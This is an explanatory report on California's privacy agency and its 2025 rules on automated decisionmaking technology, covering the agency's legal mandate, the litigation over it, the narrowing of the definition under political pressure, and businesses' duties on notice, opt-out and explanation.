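# The California Privacy Protection Agency and its rules on automated decision-making

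## The agency, its legal mandate and the limits on it

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which now goes by CalPrivacy in public, writes and enforces California's rules on how companies handle personal information. Voters created it in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act. The agency works under the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which Proposition 24 amended. In 2025 it adopted regulations on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which is roughly software that processes personal information and makes decisions about people in place of a human. Businesses must comply with the ADMT rules from January 1, 2027.

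A for-profit company that operates in California counts as a "business" under the CCPA only if it meets at least one of three thresholds: it had more than $25 million in revenue the year before (a figure the state adjusts over time); it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households each year; or it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. These figures come from the current statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), an unofficial copy in a public archive of AI-related laws. A "consumer" is any California resident.

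### From the first ballot measure to the second

Both laws go back to Alastair Mactaggart, a Bay Area real estate developer. The Los Angeles Times (2020) traced his interest to a cocktail party where a Google engineer explained how the industry tracked its users. He led a privacy initiative, and more than 629,000 voters signed petitions to put it on the 2018 ballot. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a data mining firm, had misused the personal data of tens of millions of people. In June the Legislature passed the CCPA in response to the initiative, which its proponents withdrew, as the California Court of Appeal recounted in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court* (2024).

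The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gave Californians the right to learn what a business had collected about them, to have it deleted and to forbid its sale, but enforcement was weak. Consumers could sue only over certain data breaches. The state Attorney General enforced the rest of the law, but could seek penalties only if a business failed to fix a violation within 30 days of being notified.

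The Attorney General's staff doubted that they could adequately enforce the CCPA. Stacey Schesser, who supervised consumer protection work there, told a state Senate hearing in April 2019 that she could prosecute only three privacy cases a year, even with a planned team of 23. Ireland, with an eighth of California's population, had 140 officers for the same kind of work, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2019). The office therefore backed a bill to let individuals sue over any violation of the CCPA, but a Senate committee voted it down that May. Travis LeBlanc, a former enforcement chief at the Federal Communications Commission, told the same newspaper that an attorney general runs a law enforcement office and that writing detailed regulations takes other skills.

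That September Mactaggart announced a second initiative, which would include a dedicated regulator, according to *On keynote stage, Mactaggart addresses his 'new' CCPA*, from the IAPP, the trade association of privacy professionals. He was responding to thin enforcement and to the risk that the Legislature would weaken the CCPA. In *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020*, the text he filed with the state, Mactaggart (2019) complained that lawmakers had considered many bills to amend the law before it had even taken effect, some of which would have weakened it badly. The initiative, Proposition 24, therefore allows legislators to pass only amendments that strengthen consumer privacy. *California's Proposition 24*, from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), singled out this limit for praise.

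The same reasoning applied to the agency's funding. Mactaggart told Bloomberg Government, in *California Will Be First State With Its Own Privacy Regulator*, that a guaranteed sum would spare the agency "appropriation fight sessions" in the Legislature. Tom Kemp, a technology entrepreneur who volunteered for the campaign and would later run the agency, focused on the Attorney General's constraints. In *A Closer Look at the CPRA's Privacy Protection Agency*, Kemp (2020) argued that with three cases a year, the Attorney General had to rely on a few expensive lawsuits, partly against large technology firms, and that the state was facing a deficit of more than $50 billion.

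Privacy advocates split over Proposition 24. The heads of Common Sense Media and the California NAACP supported it in the official voter guide, reproduced in the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 24* and the replies printed with it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California and the Consumer Federation of California opposed it. Most of the opponents' complaints concerned clauses unrelated to the agency, such as one they said would let companies charge more for privacy. They also predicted that the agency would let a company caught breaking the law cooperate and escape with "a slap on the wrist", and they objected that Californians would have to trust a new body in place of the courts. The second objection had some merit because the measure gave consumers no general right to sue, so the law's strength would depend on how well the agency and the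 Attorney General used their powers.

The Attorney General kept considerable enforcement power. According to *Proposition 24* (2020), the Legislative Analyst's Office's neutral analysis for voters, the state Department of Justice can still sue under the CCPA and can tell the agency to stop investigating a matter that the department takes up. The agency took over writing regulations and gained the power to investigate businesses and penalize them, subject to review by the state trial courts. Businesses no longer automatically get 30 days to fix a violation, though the agency may choose to give them time. The ballot measure extended an exemption for employee data only until January 1, 2023, so workers and job applicants have since had the same rights as other consumers.

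### What the statute tells the agency to write

Proposition 24 named 15 new subjects on which the agency had to adopt regulations. The ADMT rules are based on one of these, now Civil Code section 1798.185(a)(15). Court papers from 2023 and 2024 cite it as (a)(16) because the Legislature later renumbered the list. The paragraph requires regulations on consumers' rights of access and opt-out "with respect to a business' use of automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling". A business's response to an access request must include meaningful information about the logic of the decision process and describe its likely outcome for the consumer.

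Thomas and Desai pointed out in *California Releases Automated Decision Rules in Draft* that the CCPA never defines automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). It does define profiling, as automated processing of personal information to evaluate someone, in particular to analyze or predict things like their work performance, finances, health, tastes or movements. This definition doesn't require a decision, so it covers a program that guesses which shoes a shopper will like as well as one that scores tenants. The agency has to define profiling further by regulation. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency's replies to public comments, staff read the statute as making profiling a part of ADMT.

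The paragraph leaves several practical questions open. Suppose a bank's software scores a loan application and an employee approves the score. The paragraph does not establish whether the bank has used ADMT, or whether the applicant could have demanded a decision without the software. It sets no exceptions to the opt-out and does not list which decisions are serious enough to trigger it. It can also be read either as ordering new rights or as applying the CCPA's existing access and opt-out rights to a new technology. The California Chamber of Commerce has used the second reading to argue that the agency strayed into regulating AI (CalChamber, 2025).

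The neighboring paragraph, (a)(14), is much more detailed. It covers businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy or security, a condition the ADMT paragraph doesn't include. Such a business must carry out a cybersecurity audit every year, and the agency must design a process that makes the audits thorough and independent. The business must also regularly submit a risk assessment to the agency, weighing the benefits of its data use, to itself and everyone else, against the risks to consumers. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the activity when the risks outweigh the benefits. The voters therefore set the purpose and much of the method for audits and risk assessments, but left the agency to decide what counts as ADMT.

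### The board, the money and the directors

A five-member board governs the agency. The governor appoints two members, including the chair, and the Attorney General, the Senate and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Techwire reported that the original proposal barred members from working for a company that had faced action by the agency until a year after they left.

The agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November lists the board members as Jennifer Urban, Jill Hamer, Drew Liebert, Alastair Mactaggart and Nicole Ozer. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Urban, a law professor at Berkeley, as the first chair in March 2021, and Hamer, a lawyer and former consulting executive, in August 2025. The Senate's leader appointed Liebert, who was chief counsel to the Assembly Judiciary Committee for 18 years, in 2024. The Assembly speaker appointed Ozer, who built the technology program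 at the ACLU of Northern California, in December 2025. These appointments appear in the agency's *About CalPrivacy*, and by elimination Mactaggart holds the Attorney General's seat. Mactaggart wrote the statute and now votes on the regulations under it, sometimes against his colleagues.

Proposition 24 guaranteed the agency $5 million from the state's General Fund in its first fiscal year and $10 million a year after that, with adjustments for the cost of living. The current budget is almost twice as large. Chitambira (2026), in *Administrative & Budget Update*, an August presentation by the agency's head of administration, put the total for the year to June 2027 at $19.7 million:

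| Source of money | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| General Fund | $12,425,000 | $12,629,000 |
| Data Brokers' Registry Fund | $3,785,000 | $5,737,000 |
| Consumer Privacy Fund | $400,000 | $1,328,000 |
| Total | $16,610,000 | $19,694,000 |

The guaranteed funding barely changed, and nearly all the growth came from the two smaller funds, one tied to the agency's work on data brokers and the other funded by privacy penalties. Mactaggart's guarantee has therefore given the agency a minimum budget, but its expansion still depends on yearly budget decisions. The agency had 53 authorized positions through June 2026, according to Chitambira's February update, and the new budget adds nine. For comparison, Ireland's data protection authority had about $20 million and 150 staff in 2020. That year, Jen King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bloomberg Government she feared that $10 million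 was too little to get the California agency started.

In October 2021, the board hired its first employee, Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. It voted three to two to make him executive director, IAPP reported. He built the staff up to 45 people and left in January 2025. Kemp took over on April 1, 2025, and oversaw the adoption of the ADMT rules. On November 24, 2026, he announced that he was leaving for a job that starts in January, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*. Businesses' ADMT duties begin at about the same time.

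### The Chamber of Commerce lawsuit

Proposition 24 set July 1, 2022 as the deadline for all 15 sets of regulations, less than nine months after Soltani's appointment. The agency missed the deadline, publishing its first proposal on July 8. The state's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews new regulations, approved the final regulations on March 29, 2023. They covered 12 of the 15 subjects, leaving out ADMT, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits.

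The California Chamber of Commerce sued the next day. It asked the court to order the agency to finish the remaining rules promptly, and to bar any enforcement of Proposition 24 until a year after the last of them was final. The statute made regulations due on July 1, 2022 and allowed enforcement from July 1, 2023, so the Chamber argued that voters must have meant businesses to have a year to prepare. The agency replied that the statute set a date for enforcement and did not tie it to the completion of the rules. It had already promised not to enforce the law in the three unfinished areas until it had rules for them.

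Judge James Arguelles of the Sacramento County Superior Court gave the Chamber part of what it wanted. In his June 30 order in *California Chamber Of Commerce vs. California Privacy Protection Agency* (2023), he agreed that voters had intended a gap between a regulation's adoption and its enforcement, but he thought that delaying all enforcement because one rule was late would defeat their wish to protect privacy. He set a separate 12-month wait for each regulation. The 12 finished sets would become enforceable in March 2024, and, in his example, an ADMT rule adopted in October 2023 would become enforceable in October 2024. The Chamber welcomed the ruling as basic fairness to businesses that did not yet know the rules.

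The order delaying enforcement lasted seven months, until three judges of the California Court of Appeal unanimously reversed it on February 9, 2024. They accepted that the 2022 deadline was mandatory and that the agency had missed it, but they found no words in the measure that required a year between a rule and its enforcement. There was no explanation in the voter guide for the gap between the deadline and the start of enforcement. The judges reasoned that voters might have wanted to give businesses time, or to give a new agency time to hire staff and set up procedures, and that a court could not order the agency to wait based on a guess about which. They also noted that businesses had a softer protection, since the agency's regulations say it may consider how recently a requirement took effect before it pursues a violation.

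The agency could therefore enforce the first regulations at once. *California state appeals court restores California Privacy Protection Agency's power to enforce*, a note to clients from the law firm Foley & Lardner, warned that businesses could no longer count on a year's notice for future rules. The agency chose the long lead time before January 2027 when it wrote the ADMT rules, and the ruling did not require it.

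The appeal judges sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether to compel faster work on the missing rules. When some critics asked in November 2024 for a pause on ADMT until the Legislature had dealt with AI, Urban answered that the agency had already faced a lawsuit for being too slow and that the rules were "a question of us being mandated to do it", as IAPP reported. The Chamber, which had gone to court in 2023 to demand ADMT regulations, was objecting by early 2025 to how much the draft contained.

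### Data brokers and opt-out signals

ADMT is only part of the agency's work, and most Californians who have dealt with the agency have probably done so through its deletion platform. A 2023 state law, the Delete Act, made it responsible for overseeing data brokers, companies that trade in personal information about people they have no direct dealings with. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform opened on January 1, 2026 and lets a resident send one deletion request to every registered broker. There were more than 500 of these brokers, according to Bracy's *California privacy enforcement in 2026* (2026). Sign-ups passed 215,000 early in the year and 600,000 by November. Penalties for brokers that ignore requests began only in August, and Kemp put the average at more than 200 deletions per user, Smalley reported. The agency also sponsors bills. One became the Opt Me Out Act of 2025, which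 requires web browsers to offer a setting that signals to every site a person visits not to sell or share their data. Another, by Senator Josh Becker, strengthened deletion rights in 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026). On December 4, 2026, the agency proposed regulations on the browser signals (*CalPrivacy Releases Notice of Proposed Regulatory Action for Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS)*, 2026). They would expressly recognize Global Privacy Control, an existing signal of this kind, and require businesses to obey a signal before loading the trackers they use to sell or share data. Comments are due by January 20, 2027.

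### Federal preemption

Proposition 24 keeps the Legislature from weakening the CCPA, but it cannot bind Congress. Under preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject within federal power.

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to its budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws and regulations on AI and automated decisions for ten years. The agency was still drafting its ADMT rules, which could have become unenforceable before they were finished. In a letter of May 12, summarized in *CPPA Opposes Enforcement Moratorium in House Energy & Commerce Budget Reconciliation Bill*, the agency argued that the moratorium would undo protections that voters had approved. It urged Congress to keep its usual approach to privacy law, which is to set a national minimum that states may exceed. It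 also noted that automated processing in the workplace can expose an employee's pregnancy or sexual orientation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump pursued this aim again in an executive order that December. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it found too burdensome. It also called for a proposal for federal legislation to preempt conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but this one might lead to lawsuits and legislation that threaten the ADMT rules. It is arguable, though, whether rules based on a privacy statute are among its targets.

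The privacy bills that members of Congress introduced in 2026 could displace the CCPA and the Delete Act, and with them the ADMT rules and the agency's enforcement powers. Bloomberg Law's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2026) reported in May that the agency was sending senior staff to lobby Congress and working with like-minded states. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm that followed the board's May 1 meeting, listed preemption among the board's main concerns, as a material risk to California's protections. The CCPA was still in force in early December, when the agency opened its rulemaking on opt-out signals.

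## What counts as automated decision-making, and how the definition was narrowed

The rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply to a business only when its software counts as ADMT, a term the agency had to define itself. The agency's 2023 draft covered almost any software that helped a person reach a decision about someone, but the final definition covers only software that makes the decision without real human review. The board took 20 months to narrow the definition, under pressure from business groups, legislators and the governor.

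### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The agency published its draft on November 27, 2023, and announced it in *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023). *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) defined ADMT as any system, software or process that handles personal information and uses computation to make or execute a decision or to "facilitate human decisionmaking". The computation could be only one part of the system. The definition set no threshold for "facilitate", so a loan officer who consulted a credit score would have been using ADMT even if the score barely affected the outcome. IAPP's *CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked* likened this definition to the broadest category in Colorado's privacy regulations, "human involved automated processing".

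In 2024 staff added a threshold to the definition. The formal proposal of November 22, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it, which meant that a human used the output as "a key factor". The agency's example was a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor in a significant decision. Workplace Privacy Report pointed out that the score had to be only "a" primary factor, not "the" primary factor, so a decision could have several. The *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), from that July, explained that people's privacy can suffer when decision-makers rely heavily on software, and that using a tool that drives a decision is still "decisionmaking" even if a human makes the final decision.

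In May 2025 the agency changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace", and this wording became final. Software now counts as ADMT if it handles personal information and its computations take the place of human decision-making, either fully or substantially. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As Faegre Drinker (2025) and Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, two law firms' guides, set out the test, human involvement requires a reviewer to:

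1. know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyze that output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Coverage under the 2024 proposal depended on how much the output influenced the decision, but under the final rule it depends on what the human reviewer does. A recruiter can follow the software's advice every time without bringing the software under the rules, as long as the recruiter understands the advice, considers it alongside other information and could decide differently.

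### The definition applied to hiring and promotion

The rules address hiring and promotion decisions, so the only question in the cases below is whether the tool is ADMT.

| Case | November 2024 proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects every résumé below a set score | ADMT | ADMT |
| A recruiter reads both the score and the résumé, then decides | ADMT if the score is a key factor | Not ADMT |
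| A manager approves every output unread | ADMT | ADMT |
| A regression run in a spreadsheet picks whom to promote | ADMT | ADMT |
| A manager weighs the regression's picks against other information | ADMT if the picks are a key factor | Not ADMT |
| A spreadsheet totals colleagues' ratings for a manager who decides | Not ADMT | Probably not ADMT |

The recruiter example shows the new verb's effect, but it assumes that the recruiter reads every résumé. If the recruiter opens only those above a cutoff, the software alone has rejected the rest. In 2025, commenters asked the agency to exempt "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants by keyword. The agency refused, saying the rules should apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision with no human involved.

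A manager who approves outputs without reading them fails the second part of the test. It is less clear whether a manager who looks at each output for five seconds passes. Worker and consumer advocates wanted the rule to require enough time and resources for a meaningful review. The agency replied that analyzing an output already includes devoting the necessary time to it, but set no minimum. Businesses worried that nobody could review all "relevant" information, and the agency answered that the reviewer does not have to analyze all of it. Businesses also proposed that it should be enough for a reviewer to be equipped to analyze outputs "when appropriate," without reviewing each one. The agency did not accept this, so a company that only spot-checks its software would be taking a risk if it claimed human involvement.

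The November 2024 text gave two spreadsheet examples. In the first, a business used ADMT when it ran a regression on its best managers' personal information to find what they had in common, then looked for junior employees with the same characteristics to decide whom to promote. In the second, a manager who used a spreadsheet to combine colleagues' scores for each employee was not using ADMT, because the spreadsheet only organized human judgments. The agency deleted both examples in May 2025 as unnecessary. The final rule still exempts spreadsheets, calculators, databases and similar tools only if they do not replace human decision-making. National Law Review took the deleted regression example as a sign of how broad the definition is meant to be. Whether a tool is ADMT does not depend on how sophisticated it is, so an old statistical method in a spreadsheet can qualify even though a large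 language model does not if a recruiter properly reviews its output.

### What else the agency removed

The earlier drafts would also have let people opt out of some kinds of profiling that involved no decision. Under the 2023 version, employees and students could refuse profiling by keystroke loggers, attention monitors or emotion-detection software. People in shops, streets and other public places could refuse profiling through Wi-Fi tracking, facial recognition or license-plate readers. The draft also proposed, for board discussion, opt-outs from profiling for behavioral advertising and from the use of personal information to train ADMT.

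The final rules include none of these opt-outs. According to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the ADMT rules now apply only when a business uses ADMT for a significant decision, and staff also shortened the list of such decisions. Some workplace monitoring and some training of systems still require a risk assessment, but that does not let individuals opt out. In advertising, consumers keep their existing right to stop a business from selling or sharing their data. They mainly lost a new right to stop a company from profiling them on its own websites and apps.

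Staff also deleted the definitions of artificial intelligence, behavioral advertising, deepfakes and publicly accessible places. Removing "artificial intelligence" drew a lot of attention but probably mattered least. One commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency answered that the ADMT definition covers any technology that meets its terms, including AI, and gave a similar answer about AI agents that automate business tasks. The other cuts were more significant, and staff predicted that 90% of the businesses that initially had to comply would no longer have to, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*.

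### How the board changed course

Mactaggart led the opposition to the drafts within the board. On March 8, 2024, the board voted 3–2 to have staff prepare the papers for formal rulemaking. Urban, Vinhcent Le and Jeffrey Worthe voted in favor, and Mactaggart and Lydia de la Torre voted against. Mactaggart objected that nearly every business covered by the CCPA would have to do a risk assessment, and that in places the draft went further than both Colorado's rules and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). De la Torre asked for two more months to find a text the whole board could support, and expected lawsuits either way. Le replied that Californians deserved stronger rights than Coloradans, and that many of the organizations calling the draft too broad had "a vested interest" in that conclusion, IAPP reported.

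The board voted 4–1 on November 8, 2024, to open formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart the only dissenter. Industry groups had asked the board to narrow or abandon the rules, according to Miller's *California privacy regulator advances automated decision-making rules* (2024). Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024) reported that Urban told them staff could address their concerns during formal rulemaking. The majority was less firm than the count suggests, because some members already wanted looser rules, according to *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions*, from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

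Over the following months the agency lost both Soltani and Le, the board member who had led the drafting. On February 19, 2025, the last day for comments, 18 state legislators sent a letter on the Legislature's letterhead, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025). They wrote that the agency had no authority to regulate AI and should redraft all of its proposed regulations to minimize their cost. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the lead signer, confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter (*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule*, 2025). The Chamber declined to say whether it had played a role. The letter still shows that 18 legislators were willing to sign those views, but it isn't independent of the Chamber's own comments.

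The board began to retreat on April 4, 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025) describes three replacements that staff offered for the ADMT definition. One was broader than the proposal and would have covered technology that merely assists a human decision with a material impact on consumers. Another used the phrase "substantially replace". The narrowest covered only decisions made by a machine without human oversight. The board mostly discussed the first two, and Mactaggart found even "substantially replace" too vague. He warned that "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties" if the rules passed, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). Urban replied that "the conversation we're having right now is inviting litigation", according to IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*.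 By the end of the meeting, the members had told staff to cut the text.

Nearly 30 unions, privacy groups and digital rights groups then wrote to the agency, urging it to keep going. Governor Newsom urged the opposite in an April 23 letter obtained for KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. He warned of "significant unintended consequences" and substantial costs, and told the board that it could carry out Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". The retreat had already begun, but Newsom, who appoints two of the five board members, also wrote that his office had been telling agency staff the same thing for a year.

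On May 1 the board unanimously approved the narrower text for another round of comments. It adopted the regulations 5–0 with almost no changes on July 24, and the Office of Administrative Law approved them on September 22. IAPP reported that Mactaggart voted yes and reminded colleagues that "nothing is written in stone".

### The argument over the agency's authority

Much of this pressure rested on a legal argument, which the legislators' letter and the business comments made in similar terms:

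1. A state agency may adopt a regulation only if a law permits or requires it to.
2. Proposition 24 never mentions AI, and the Legislature has not given the agency power over AI since.
3. The agency is a privacy regulator, and its power over ADMT extends only to rights of access and opt-out.
4. AI policy involves hard choices about innovation, jobs and safety, which belong to the Legislature and the governor.

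The critics concluded that the draft was a general AI regulation and that the agency had to cut it back. The think tank TechFreedom (2025) added that the proposed definition covered "virtually all software" and so forced AI rules into a privacy law.

Nobody disputes that Proposition 24 doesn't mention AI. The agency answered that the statute orders regulations on ADMT, including profiling, and allows any others needed to further the CCPA's purposes. The CCPA protects personal information whatever technology processes it. Jake Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, made the same point to KQED, calling AI rules "really a part of privacy law" because they govern how companies use information about people. The agency has the better case, since it would be strange if a law on automated decisions stopped applying once the software was AI. But its answer is a weaker defense of some parts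 of the drafts, such as the ADMT duties for training systems that can generate deepfakes, which are only distantly related to a right to opt out of an automated decision.

The critics had a stronger textual argument about the word "automated". A public comment in the agency's files traced the phrase "automated decisionmaking" to the GDPR, which addresses decisions "based solely on automated processing", and argued that the dictionary meaning of "automated" also excludes human control. Under this reading, the agency could not regulate a tool that only advises a person. But as the agency pointed out, the CCPA does not limit the ADMT rules to "solely" automated decisions. The statute also counts profiling as ADMT, even though profiling need not lead to a decision.

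Voters had already ordered the agency to write these rules, and Proposition 24 bars the Legislature from weakening the CCPA, so legislators who wanted less regulation could not simply repeal the mandate. Lobbying the board was one of their few other options.

The board gave the critics much of what they wanted. CalChamber had asked the agency to limit opt-outs to significant decisions made without human involvement, and the final rule is close to that. But the agency did not accept the critics' argument. It maintained that it had the authority to adopt both the proposed and the revised definitions, so the same dispute would return if a future board tried to widen the definition.

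### The charge that the agency gutted its rules

Privacy groups and unions thought the revisions conceded too much. "With each iteration they've gotten weaker and weaker", Kara Williams of EPIC told CalMatters, and she linked the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Her colleague John Davisson told the board in July that the risk assessment rules had been "hollowed out in troubling ways". Snow said the governor's letter contained "industry talking points". Ivan Fernández of the California Federation of Labor Unions objected that automated tools can take over human decisions completely, with little or no oversight, according to IAPP. The final rule still covers such decisions if they are significant. The unions lost more on tools that monitor workers or advise their managers.

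Swati Chintala of the advocacy group TechEquity told the May 1 meeting that an employer "could self-certify itself out of coverage" by claiming that its system does not substantially replace human decisions (Privacy Daily, *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft*, 2025). Other commenters said businesses had used this tactic to get around New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. They also cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's answer even when they are free to reject it.

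The agency replied that a business cannot exempt itself by certification, because using ADMT without following the rules violates the CCPA whatever the business calls it. That is legally correct, but in practice the business is the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet the test. If it wrongly concludes that they do, it sends no notice, and applicants may never learn that there was anything to challenge. Automation bias is a separate weakness, because a reviewer can honestly pass all three parts of the test and still defer to the software almost every time. The "key factor" wording was written to cover that kind of reliance.

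The agency said in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that a narrower definition would be simpler for businesses to implement and would bring California closer to other jurisdictions. It also said the definition would focus on the riskier use of ADMT, in which no human is involved. The agency did not cite any finding that heavy reliance on software is harmless. Such a finding would have contradicted what staff wrote in July 2024. On alignment with other jurisdictions, Manatt judged that the final definition is closer to the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions but narrower than Colorado's approach.

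But "gutted" is too strong a word for the rules employers face. *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations*, by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, called them the most stringent in the United States on the use of AI and other automated tools in employment decisions. TechNet, an industry group, still considered them too broad in July 2025. The agency also wrote that it was narrowing the scope "at this time" and reserved the right to revisit the definition. Widening it again would require a new rulemaking and three board votes. Mactaggart is still on the board, Le no longer is, and Ozer, formerly of the ACLU of Northern California, has since joined.

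## What a business owes people when a machine makes a significant decision

A business that uses ADMT has duties toward the people involved only when the technology makes a "significant decision" about them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define this as a decision that results in providing or denying something in one of five areas:

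| Area | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Financial or lending services | Loans and credit, money transfers, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing, installment plans |
| Housing | Any home, residence or sleeping place, permanent or temporary |
| Education | Admission; degrees, diplomas and certificates; suspension and expulsion |
| Employment and contracting | Hiring; pay and bonuses; assignment of work to employees; promotion; demotion, suspension and termination |
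| Healthcare | Diagnosis, prevention and treatment of disease; assessment or care of a person's health |

Advertising never counts as a significant decision. Housing software is also exempt if it checks only whether a unit is vacant and whether the customer has paid, as when a booking site gives a room to the first person who pays for it.

The November 2024 proposal also listed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services. It covered decisions about "access to" a service as well as decisions to provide or deny it. The agency cut all of these in May 2025, again to make the rules easier for businesses to implement, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. A supermarket whose software bars a shopper after a facial match would therefore have no ADMT duties. The effect of cutting "access to" is harder to predict. Software that moves a patient down a clinic's waiting list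 affects access to care, but the clinic could argue that it has not denied care.

The CCPA narrows the list further by exempting much of the data that other laws on banking, credit reports and medical records already protect, so many loan and treatment decisions will probably fall outside the ADMT rules. Employers have had no comparable exemption since the one for worker data expired in 2023, so the rules are likely to matter most at work. An insurance company, for example, must follow the CCPA for data about its own employees and job applicants, but not for data that the state's Insurance Code governs. Independent contractors get a little less protection than employees, because software that only assigns their work does not make a significant decision, though software that sets their pay does.

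### Notice before the decision

Under § 7220, a business must give people a pre-use notice no later than when it collects the data it plans to process with ADMT. If it already holds the data for another purpose, it must give the notice before processing that data with ADMT. It may combine this notice with the privacy notice that the CCPA already requires at collection. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, advises clients that job applicants and employees must receive the notice too.

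The notice must state the specific purpose of the technology; "to make a significant decision" is too generic under the regulations. It must tell people how to opt out, how to appeal, or which exception frees the business from offering an opt-out. It must also mention the right to an explanation and the ban on retaliating against anyone who uses these rights. The notice must describe in plain language what kinds of personal information affect the output, how the business uses that output, and how it would decide about someone who opts out. The business can put this description behind a link. If a person takes part in the decision without meeting the test for human involvement, the notice must describe that person's role. For example, an employer whose managers approve the software's choices without reading them would have to disclose roughly that.

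One notice can cover several tools or repeated use of the same tool. The regulations give the example of an employer that screens résumés with one program and evaluates applicants' voices, facial expressions and gestures with another. An employer that regularly assigns work by software can likewise notify its employees once rather than for every assignment. This spares people identical notices, but an employee may have forgotten the notice by the time a decision harms them.

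### The right to opt out and its three exceptions

Section 7221 lets consumers refuse the use of ADMT for a significant decision. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out, and if it deals with people online, one must be a form reachable from the pre-use notice. A cookie banner does not qualify. The business may ask for the details it needs to find the right person, but it may not require an account or formal proof of identity. If the request arrives before processing starts, the business must not start; otherwise, it has 15 business days to stop and must tell its vendors to stop as well. It must generally wait 12 months before asking the person to reconsider.

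A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it qualifies for one of three exceptions:

1. **Human appeal.** The business lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output, has the authority to overturn the decision, and considers whatever the person submits. The appeal must be easy to file.
2. **Admission and hiring.** The business uses the tool solely to assess how well someone would perform at work or in an educational program. The tool must work for that purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate.
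3. **Work allocation and pay.** The business uses the tool solely to assign work or set compensation, and the tool meets the same two conditions.

Under the appeal exception, any business can offer an appeal instead of an opt-out for any significant decision, and the consumer has no say in which is available. A business that qualifies for the hiring or pay exception does not have to offer either for the decisions that exception covers. Neither exception covers promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal, so an employer that automates those decisions must offer an opt-out or an appeal.

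The conditions on hiring tools limit which ones qualify for the exception to the opt-out. The regulations exclude several things from "performance at work", including an applicant's interest in joining a union or in looking for other jobs. A program that predicts which applicants will soon quit would probably not qualify, since it does not assess their ability to do the job. But § 7221 does not specify how an employer should establish that a tool works and does not discriminate, and the employer makes that judgment first. If the employer is wrong, it was never entitled to the exception and has been denying applicants their opt-out.

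The final text is stricter than the proposal on one point, because the agency removed a fourth exception for tools that businesses use for security, fraud prevention and safety. Businesses may still leave sensitive details about those subjects out of their notices and explanations.

### An explanation on request

Section 7222 gives consumers the right to ask how a business used ADMT to make a decision about them. The business must verify who is asking, since the answer contains personal information. It must then explain why it used the technology, how the technology processed the person's information to reach its output, and how that output affected the decision. The explanation may include the output, such as a score, and the parameters behind it. If the business plans to use the same output for another significant decision, it must say so. A business that has used ADMT on someone more than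 four times in 12 months may summarize the outputs instead of explaining each one.

The business has 10 business days to confirm that it has received the request and 45 calendar days to answer it. It can take another 45 days if it tells the person why. The same limits apply to appeals.

The main gap in this right is that a business may leave trade secrets out of both the pre-use notice and the explanation. A software vendor is likely to regard the weight its program gives each factor as a trade secret, and that weight may be what a rejected applicant wants to know. The explanation must still enable the person to understand how the technology produced the result, so saying only that the method is confidential would not be enough.

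People also have to know that they can ask. The 2024 proposal would have required another notice after an adverse decision, but the agency deleted that requirement. Someone who has lost a job or been turned down for an apartment therefore has to remember the pre-use notice and act on it.

### One rejected applicant

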